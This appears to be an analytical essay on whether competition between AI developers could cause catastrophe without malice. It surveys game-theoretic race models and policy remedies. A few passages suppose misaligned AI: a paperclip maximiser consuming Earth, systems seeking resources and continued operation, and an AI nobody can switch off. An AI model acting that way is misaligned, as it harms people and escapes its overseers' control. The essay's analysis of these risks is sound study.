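# Whether competitive pressure alone, without malice, could lead to an AI catastrophe

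## The claim and what it would take to be true

Most advanced AI comes from companies competing for customers, and the countries they are based in compete for power. A long-running argument in AI safety holds that this rivalry could cause a catastrophe nobody wants, ranging from a million deaths to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In this account, each developer would prefer to be careful but expects to fall behind if it is, so all of them move faster than any of them thinks wise. The argument depends on competitive pressure, meaning the disadvantage an actor faces for being slower or more careful than its rivals.

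Writers use different thresholds for "catastrophe". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reserve the word for 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, apply it once a disaster affects about a tenth of the world's population. An argument that competitive pressure could cause a million deaths may fall well short of both thresholds.

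### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that if competent rivals who wish nobody ill have a technology that can do harm on a vast scale, competition between them will lead to disaster. The claim depends on the technology as well as the competition, since shoemakers also compete without causing catastrophes. The weak form is that competition is the main reason known dangers go uncorrected. People may know about a flaw and how to fix it, but put off the fix because it would set them back a month.

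*A Race to Extinction* (Harvard International Review, 2023) comes close to the strong form. It argues that rivalry between the United States and China speeds up development, which leaves less time to learn how to control AI systems, and that an uncontrolled system may wipe out life on Earth. Surveys of AI risk tend to be more guarded. Grey and Segerie classify race dynamics as "risk amplifiers", which make other dangers more likely and more severe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Sienicki and Sienicki also hold that competition often acts indirectly, such as through less thorough evaluation or earlier release. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists competitive dynamics as a separate risk but still defines it by the greater chance that rivals release unsafe systems.

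A car crash shows how much the two forms differ. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), the engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

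This is about as strong as evidence from a single case gets for the weak form. The danger was known, the remedy was already in the car, and it was disabled partly because of rivalry, with some worry about careers mixed in. The case is very weak evidence for the strong form. A thousand like it would prove that rivals cut corners, but not that a cut corner can kill a million people or that nobody would step in along the way. Sienicki and Sienicki state the general rule that evidence for one step of a path to disaster does not support the whole path. Defenders of the strong form have to show separately how the harm spreads and why attempts to stop it fail. If they are claiming extinction, they also have to show why nobody survives or recovers.

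The two forms also differ on malice. Suppose a company in a hurry skimps on security, and a terrorist steals its model and uses it to kill people. Competition left a known danger uncorrected, so the weak form holds, but the case doesn't support the strong form because the deaths depended on someone who intended to kill.

### Malice, accident and indifference

Malice is the intention to cause large-scale harm. Wanting to win is not malice, even when a company or a general pursues victory ruthlessly. An accident is unintended harm caused by an error or a surprise. Grey and Segerie give a small example from the training of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI's researchers accidentally flipped a plus to a minus in the reward function, and while they slept, the training produced a fluent model that wrote the most offensive text it could.

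Indifference is harder to define. It covers cases where nobody intends the harm and the system causing it, such as a market, an institution or an AI, gives it no weight. Unlike an accident, which usually involves a mistake that somebody can fix, this kind of harm may occur without any mistake.

Markets and institutions do not account for costs that fall on others, which economists call externalities. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a brake part. A failed brake endangers pedestrians and other drivers, none of whom chose the car. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the point to AI, where companies have little reason to spend money preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. People inside the institution may know about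 the harm. According to Grey and Segerie, Ford learned that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode in rear-end collisions, estimated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and kept making the car. The decision was deliberate, but nobody at Ford was trying to kill motorists.

Selection can eliminate a value even if those who hold it never decide to give it up. The best-known illustration is in *Meditations on Moloch*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014). Rats settle an island with plenty of food, and they have time for art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Groups that drop art and forage all day then leave more offspring, and after enough generations there is no art, although the artistic rats never changed their minds about it. Careful AI companies could disappear in the same way, staying careful while they lose customers, staff and investors to less careful competitors.

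Finally, an AI system can be indifferent to people whom its goals leave out. This is one form that misalignment, the pursuit of aims that a system's developers or users did not intend, could take. Harvard International Review uses the stock example of a very capable system told to increase a factory's paperclip output, which turns the whole Earth into metal for the purpose, without any hatred of the people in the way. Sienicki and Sienicki accept the logic, since resources and continued operation can help with many goals, but they add that an incentive in an idealised model does not show that any particular trained system will act on it.

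These problems call for different remedies. A liability law can make Ford pay for the harm its fuel tanks cause. It does less to stop competition from favouring the least careful companies if they can move abroad, and it does nothing to change the goals of an AI system that is already running. The problems can also reinforce one another, since a market that rewards firms for ignoring harm to others will favour the firms with the least reason to check what their AI systems fail to take into account.

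### The trap in numbers

Alexander calls the general pattern a multipolar trap, in which competitors sacrifice something they all value for an advantage, everyone else follows, and they all end up with neither the advantage nor what they sacrificed. The essay names the force behind such traps Moloch, after a figure in an Allen Ginsberg poem, and lists four things that have held them back so far: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. Alexander argues that technology weakens the first three. The essay argues by analogy, so it explains how an outcome that everyone hates can come about, but not how often it does.

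The prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, models the trap with two players. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to present the case for racing, which they then attack. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| | Developer B holds back | Developer B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
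| **Developer A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A gets more by racing in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both held back. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither actor can gain by changing only its own choice. *Moloch*, Ruby and Ravid's reference entry on Alexander's idea, describes the trap as a bad Nash equilibrium.

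Real companies make repeated, incremental choices about safety. Askell and colleagues describe how rivals could lower safety step by step in response to one another, in a race to the bottom. One company trims its safety work and gains speed. Its expected place in the race rises and everyone else's falls, which gives the others a reason to trim too. They end up in roughly the same positions as if none had trimmed, but with riskier products. In the extreme case, winning has almost no value even for the winner.

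All this depends on the order of the payoffs, which is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. A now gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, so mutual restraint becomes a second equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile, because A still loses nothing by racing if B holds back, and gets 1 instead of 0 if B races. A developer that distrusts its rival would therefore race under these payoffs too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race.

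The order can also differ in the opposite direction. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option earn 2 each per round, and two who both choose the safe one earn 1 each. Without any risk of disaster, both players do better by being unsafe, so there is no dilemma. Mutual safety brings the higher total only when the risk accumulated through unsafe play can exceed about 13 per cent. In formal race models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the choice between racing (developing at full speed) and pacing (holding capability near the level that safety work can support) also depends on the size of the hazard. So two developers who think the danger is slight may not see themselves as facing a dilemma.

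### Structure as a cause of harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe brought this way of thinking into AI policy in 2019. Analysts at the time sorted the risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically and often maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed also considering structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people make choices.

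Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. They conclude from the case that, in many situations, changing how one person behaves would leave the risk about the same. This is true of the payoff table. If a more scrupulous person took charge of developer A, B would have the same reasons to race as before.

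The later paper *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) keeps the distinction, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the point that dividing risks into accidents and misuse neglects structural risk. It adds that race dynamics raise risks of all kinds. But structural pressures seldom cause harm by themselves. The Uber crash, which at first looked like a technical failure, required both pressure on the engineers and their own decision to switch off the brake.

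### Five links

Spelled out, the strong form is a chain:

1. Moving first pays.
2. Caution costs speed.
3. The harm falls on everyone, including people who had no say.
4. No agreement or law binds the rivals.
5. The resulting haste ends in catastrophe.

If the first four conditions hold, they explain why rivals would rush ahead despite dangers they know about. That is most of what the weak form of the claim requires. The strong form also requires the fifth condition.

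Developers have different reasons to hurry. Companies want the profit and market share that come from moving first. Armed forces fear facing an enemy whose weapons decide at machine speed. People with utopian hopes have a reason to hurry even without a rival, because if AI can cure diseases, some patients will die waiting for it.

The commercial advantage of being first is uncertain. Askell and colleagues list the usual benefits, such as patents, first pick of scarce data, hardware and talent, and customers who find it inconvenient to switch. But they also cite research which finds that latecomers often do better because they can free-ride on the pioneer's work. When latecomers have the advantage, they concede, a race to the bottom is less likely. States hope for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small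 lead would be enough, and point out that a rival can steal the model.

The premise that caution slows developers down is easier to accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to one that does not. Demand for safety works against this pressure, but buyers will pay for safety only if they can recognise it, and few can inspect a neural network.

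A catastrophe that harms everyone also harms the developer who raced, which gives that developer a reason to avoid it. Askell and colleagues observe that a company will take some account of a disaster that hurts the company or its customers, though it may still give the disaster too little weight. A firm also cannot pay out more than it owns, so its potential losses from lawsuits reach their limit long before the death toll does. That limit better explains why developers would neglect a risk to a million strangers than why they would risk their own lives. To race despite a risk of extinction, a developer must believe that the risk is small or that somebody else will take it anyway.

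Institutions change, so the missing law could still be introduced. Drug companies also rush to market, but Askell and colleagues think they most likely avoid a race to the bottom because regulators, courts and buyers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. States are harder to restrain because no higher authority can impose rules on them. Yet rivals signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty during the Cold War, and the Montreal Protocol restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite both as proof that governments can sometimes agree to hold back a dangerous technology, at least for a while.

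The last step, from haste to catastrophe, has the least evidence behind it. Several paths could lead there without anyone intending it, and each needs its own argument about how the harm grows and why nobody stops it. If every step in the argument has an 80 per cent chance of holding and the steps are independent, all of them will hold about one time in three. The steps are not really independent, since a bigger advantage from moving first also makes an agreement harder to reach. The true figure could be well above or below a third, and most of the uncertainty is about the last step.

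## Why developers who want safety may still cut it

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. If Hassabis and Amodei meant it, they want more safety than either can get by acting alone. The prisoner's dilemma explains why neither pauses, but its two-by-two table can't show how much safety rivals will give up, or how hostile they have to be before they give it up. Researchers have tried to work this out with several formal models of AI races in which nobody wants a disaster.

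### The 2013 race model

Most later work builds on or argues with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so any increase in safety reduces a team's speed by the same amount. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

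A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hostility, since a company that expects the winner to take most of its customers has high enmity too. The mathematics requires only that a disaster wipes out the value of the AI for everybody, and Armstrong and colleagues don't specify a death toll.

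The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much ground as it would by going from the lowest possible ability to the highest. If μ is 10, it gains a tenth of that.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

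- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The expected gain is εes/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

The team keeps cutting as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and so does everyone else. They stop when es/μ = 1/n, which gives

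s = μ/(en)

whenever μ is below en. If μ is en or more, cutting never pays and every team stays at s = 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. Teams stop short of zero safety because the prize shrinks as they cut. An AI that will probably cause a disaster isn't worth much to whoever builds it first.

The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* has a more general version of this test, which divides the proportional fall in a developer's chance of a safe outcome by the proportional rise in its chance of winning. The developer gains by moving resources from safety to capability if the result is smaller than the fraction of the prize's value it would lose if its rival won. For example, a shortcut that makes a safe outcome 1 per cent less likely and victory 10 per cent more likely benefits the developer if it would lose more than a tenth of the prize's value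 if its rival won. If the shortcut made victory only 1 per cent more likely, it would benefit only a developer that thought a rival's success worse than a disaster.

### What teams know about each other

In the second version of the 2013 model, each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams take more precautions, since their capability gives them room to do so. The most capable team wins, and the average risk of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ is below en − e + 1. The formula applies only when there is some enmity (e > 0).

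In the third version, every team knows everything, and the outcome depends on the top two teams. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e before the runner-up gains by undercutting it. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader takes a 70 per cent risk of disaster to stay in front. The average risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) for μ up to e. For larger μ, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) is added to this.

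These formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 50% | 68% | 58% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The alarming risks in the first two rows are for teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is an extreme attitude. The third row is better evidence that catastrophe doesn't require ill will. Ten teams that each consider a rival's success only a fifth as bad as a disaster still face a 50 per cent risk when they know nothing about one another. In that version, the risk depends only on the product of n and e, so these ten teams face the same risk as two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

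In the last row, by contrast, doubling the importance of ability completely removes the risk for two ignorant teams, however much they dislike each other's success. Armstrong and colleagues do not estimate μ for real AI development, so the percentages show how the incentives work but can't serve as forecasts.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that giving teams more information can increase the danger. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut safety, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. As μ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins) grows, the risk falls quickly when teams know only their own capability, because the winner cuts safety only if every team is weak. The risk falls much more slowly when all capabilities are public, because one close rival is enough to make the leader cut safety. Keeping capabilities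 secret might therefore help in some races, but they note that secrecy can also interfere with the trust that rivals need to reach agreements.

Lowering enmity always helps in this model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. A loser then gets some benefit from the donations, and the winner gains less from coming first. Suppose two firms have an enmity of 1, and each pledges two-thirds of the prize. If they regard money given away as half as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls to 0.5, which moves them from the first row of the table to the fourth. The winner would have to keep its promise, though, and Bova and colleagues concede that AI might make a firm powerful enough to break it.

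### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In the 2013 model, somebody always builds the AI, so teams can't compare winning with a world in which nobody builds it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines when achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) has negative expected value for the firm that achieves it. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. The catastrophe in their model is existential.

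Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while spending more on safety makes a disaster less likely but delays the result. If more firms divide the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

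Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer any catastrophe a rival caused. Suppose that a safe victory is worth 5 to a company, a rival's safe victory is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −10. If safety and catastrophe are equally likely whoever wins, winning has an expected value of −2.5 and letting a rival win has an expected value of −5. The company would rather that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather build it itself.

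Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer this to explain why some AI executives warn about extinction while spending billions on development. It fits, but so would a few other explanations. An executive might think the danger is real but small, or might overestimate how well the company's own precautions work.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. In a concentrated industry, it can make AGI safer because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. If there are more firms than the critical number, it makes AGI more dangerous. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few developers.

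### The suicide region

Most people would expect rivals to hold back if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that its size makes no difference to the decision to move first. In Tan's model two players race to deploy AGI, the winner takes everything, and the disaster is global ruin. The prize is worth V, deployment costs I, the AI turns out safe with probability π, and ruin costs each player D. The player who deploys first expects

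πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the player who comes second expects

−(1 − π)D.

The ruin term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

In one example, the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, ruin causes a loss of 1,000, and the chance of safety is 80 per cent. The first mover expects to lose 130 and the second mover expects to lose 200. If ruin causes a loss of 10,000 instead, they expect to lose 1,930 and 2,000. Going first is better by 70 in both cases.

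Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss. If the loss from ruin, D, is 1,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5. Above 262.5, a player who deploys expects to gain, but the two players together expect to gain only if the prize is worth more than 512.5, since ruin hits both. A larger D raises the top of the region but not the bottom, so the worse the disaster, the wider the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss.

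The algebra is right, but it depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the risk. Both expressions use the same chance of safety, so a player who holds back expects the rival to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. Suppose that holding back gave safety researchers enough time to raise the chance of safety from 80 to 90 per cent. The second mover would then expect to lose 100, compared with the first mover's 130. If ruin meant a loss of 10,000, raising the chance to just 81 per cent would make waiting the better choice. As long as waiting reduces the risk at all, the reason to wait gets stronger as the possible disaster gets worse.

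Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already begun and that rivals will accelerate by default. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide beforehand whether to cooperate, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Which model fits depends on whether a developer's restraint can change what its rivals do. Tan's result is probably best read as describing developers who no longer believe it can.

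Wanting safety can make things worse. If a developer believes its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 170 when the loss from ruin is 1,000, and to 1,070 when the loss is 10,000. So the developers most afraid of a disaster have the most reason to rush if they also think they are more careful than their rivals, and they can't all be right about that.

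A penalty paid only by the player who deploys would remain in the comparison. Tan calculates that it would have to be twice the cost of ruin to remove the suicide region, and accepts that no company or government could put up that much money. Smaller penalties would shrink the region. Sharing the prize would also shrink it, for much the same reason that a windfall clause helps in the 2013 model.

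### How much of the haste comes from competition

None of this establishes how much of the danger comes from rivalry. Developers might also hurry because they are impatient for profit, or because they aren't concerned about most of the people they endanger. Gan (2026) separates these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Gan models three AI companies during the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, by which Gan means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A company can slow down by using less of its computing power to make models more capable, which gives safety research more time to build up.

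Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. Three companies acting together would accept the month for a cut of 0.25 per cent in the cumulative hazard, which is close to percentage points of risk when the figures are small. A company in the race demands 8.3 per cent. Gan divides that figure as follows:

- Impatience accounts for 0.25, because profits that arrive later are worth less.
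- Harm to others accounts for 0.50, because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates.
- The contest accounts for 7.5, because arriving earlier improves a company's chance of taking the commercial prize from the other two.

On these numbers the contest makes up about nine-tenths of the pressure to hurry. Its share of the extra risk is harder to pin down:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
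|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, but each counts only its share of the hazard | 0.33% | 12% |
| One common rule sets the pace for all | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule if it is done first, but only the remaining 39 per cent if companies already count all the hazard they create. The average is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A company that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it creates behaves as if every benefit of speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

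Even in a model where the contest dominates, the risk of catastrophe reaches 75 per cent only if companies can also leave most of the danger to others. Without that condition, the risk is a third, which is still appalling.

The 7.5 also deserves suspicion. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, calculated how strong the contest would have to be to make them do so, and got 7.5 as the remainder. Gan acknowledges that this assumption largely determines the contest's share of the pressure. The resulting contest isn't absurdly strong, since a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. But the 7.5 would also include any other reason companies had to hurry.

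One likely reason developers cut safety is that they think the danger is smaller than 75 per cent. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed to 25 per cent, the contest's share of the extra risk falls to 69 per cent if it is counted first and 20 per cent if it is counted second, or 44 per cent on average. Below about 11.8 per cent the calculation stops working, because impatience and unconcern for others alone push companies past the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. A developer who shares those estimates would hurry even if being first earned it nothing extra.

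In Gan's model, restraint by one company reduces the risk, though far less than a rule for everyone. If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also fairly hopeful about such commitments, and expect competitors to slow down in response to a convincing one.

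### If the prize is shared or safety comes cheap

Real markets seldom have a single winner. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a market where every player has a product and the strongest product is likely to win or take the largest share. In this model, looser restrictions make a product stronger, and the least restricted product determines the risk for everyone. A player who is more careful than the rest weakens its own product without making anyone safer, so all players end up with the same level of restriction, which is set by the player who most wants to win.

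In Polborn's numerical example, the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. If a product 10 per cent stronger than its rival has about 1.3 times the rival's chance of winning, two players accept a 7 per cent risk of catastrophe. If it has about 17 times the rival's chance, they accept a 42 per cent risk. These are the safest equilibria, and there is always another in which everyone drops all restraint. The danger therefore remains even without the assumption of a single winner, and it depends on how much a small lead helps.

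Polborn cites the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending the human race, but later agreed to continue if the chance of ignition was below about three in a million. Polborn regards such precision as fantasy, since the real question was whether the physicists had chosen the right model.

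Models differ on whether more competitors increase the risk. In Gan's, two companies face a 53 per cent risk, three face 75 per cent, and four or five face 81 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, also find that splitting an industry adds to the danger. But in an earlier model of Polborn's, two rivals are usually the worst case, and the risk falls from 42 per cent with two to 32 per cent with five. In that model, an extra player adds no new source of danger, and a slight advantage is less likely to beat four opponents than one. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually raise the risk, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Recommending or opposing mergers on the basis of any one of these models would be rash.

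The race models also assume that safety work always slows a developer down. Some of it probably doesn't, because customers prefer a system that reliably follows instructions, and a developer who cut that work would fall behind competitors. The models apply to the remaining safety work, which doesn't help sell the product.

Making safety research more productive lowers the risk, but companies offset part of the gain by speeding up. In Gan's model, a 25 per cent rise in productivity would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if companies kept to their old speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. Requiring every company to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers the risk only to 54 per cent, again because companies also put more into capability research. Combining that requirement with a common rule on pace lowers the risk to 4 per cent.

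*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) reaches a more encouraging result about very dangerous technology. In its model, each of two firms can deploy early to win a larger market share, or wait and test. Early deployment shows everyone whether the technology is safe, and a firm can withdraw it if it isn't. When the risk that the technology is unsafe is low, both firms may rush. When the risk is higher, too few deploy early, because each hopes to learn from the other's experiment. When it is higher still, neither deploys early.

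In Choi and colleagues' model, danger eventually stops firms from rushing, whereas in Tan's model it never does. A firm that deploys an unsafe product in Choi and colleagues' model bears part of the cost as liability, which it can avoid by waiting. In Tan's model, no firm can avoid global ruin by waiting. Choi and colleagues assume that firms can withdraw an unsafe product, so their model suits a faulty product that kills some of its users. It excludes disasters caused by an AI system that nobody can switch off, which Tan's model suits better.

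Most of these models also leave out what rivals learn from watching each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, and in Gan's, each company chooses one research share for the whole period. Fudenberg and Koh object that such a static race leaves no room for coordination over time. Hassabis's answer in January 2026 was conditional on what everyone else did, and a developer who must choose before seeing anyone else's choice cannot act on such a condition.

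## When self-interested rivals slow down

Developers who can see what their rivals are doing and change speed in response may find it in their interest to hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out how dangerous the technology has to be for this to happen.

Two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is its total past progress, measured in years of full-speed work. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, the threshold takes two years to rise as much as a firm's capability does in one year of racing.

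There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm exceeds it, both firms face the same risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The rate at which disaster strikes can stay constant or grow with the distance above the threshold. A pause brings this rate back to zero only once safety has caught up.

Each firm considers its own profit but not harm to anyone else. Its profit grows at rate α for each year of its own full-speed progress and shrinks at rate β for each year of its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

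### How much danger it takes

The simplest case has a constant hazard, λ, whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both race, their profits grow at α − β a year, but they face the hazard. If both pace, their profits grow only at g(α − β), and they face no hazard. With a discount rate of r, each firm's expected profits, as a multiple of its current annual profit, are:

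- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace
- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race

Pacing together is therefore at least as good as racing together when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The discount rate does not affect this comparison. If g is 0.5 and profits would grow by 10 per cent a year with both firms racing, pacing halves that growth. The firms do at least as well by pacing together once the hazard reaches 5 per cent a year.

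Below that level of danger, 5 per cent a year, no understanding to pace forever can last. Either firm could break away and race, and would then earn at least as much as if both had raced, whatever its rival did. That threshold is high by most standards. At 4 per cent a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is about one in three, and the firms would take that risk because they weigh it only against their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms gave any weight to society's losses.

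Once the hazard exceeds the lower cutoff, pacing becomes an equilibrium, but racing also remains one until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. The table gives both cutoffs for α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, which keeps α − β at 0.1.

| Outcome | Annual hazard if g = 0.5 | Annual hazard if g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing is an equilibrium | Below 5% | Below 2% |
| Racing and pacing are both equilibria | 5% to 15% | 2% to 6% |
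| Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not | Above 15% | Above 6% |

Racing can persist in the middle range because slowing down alone costs more than slowing down together. A firm that paces gives up growth from its own progress, at a cost of (1 − g)α. It gets (1 − g)β back only if its rival paces too, because the rival's progress then does less damage to its profits. When the firms are level, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger either, because the rival takes the lead. A firm that is ahead can gain a short period of safety by waiting at the threshold while its rival catches up, but this is worth the lost growth only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α.

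Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold. The leader is level with safety and slightly ahead of its rival. If it slows down and the rival keeps racing, its expected profits are 0.3396 times their initial rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. If the rival joins it in pacing after catching up, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety. Both patterns of behaviour are equilibria, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one real firms would settle into.

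The middle range widens as β rises, so firms are more likely to get stuck in a race both would rather leave when each one's progress badly hurts the other. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms then give up less growth by pacing themselves. But when the hazard rises with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Firms can also wait too long to slow down. With a hazard of 10 per cent a year, a discount rate of 15 per cent and g at 0.5, firms that start level with safety expect 10 times their current annual profit if both pace and 6.7 times if both race. Firms already past the threshold must first pause until safety catches up, and during the pause they still face the hazard but forgo growth. If the pause would last more than about three and a quarter years, they do better by racing on, even though each would have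 been willing to pace from the start.

The result for low hazards does not rule out partial restraint. Fudenberg and Koh prove that constant racing is the only possible outcome if firms also discount the future heavily enough, but for α = 0.3 and β = 0.2 their proof applies only if the discount rate is at least 125 per cent a year. In the middle range, patient firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold than by pacing. Cooperation between firms that care only about profit may therefore involve some danger.

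Greater danger favours restraint in this model, unlike in Tan's race to deploy, because each firm's caution can depend on the other's.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies use AI systems internally before they release them, so a rival may not learn of an advance until months later. In another version of the model, new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period and bring profit and risk only when the firm deploys them. A firm can break an understanding to pace and race undetected throughout that period. Its rival starts racing when it finds out, but can't close the gap because both firms are then moving at full speed. If g is 0.5 and the delay is a year, the firm that cheated keeps a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work.

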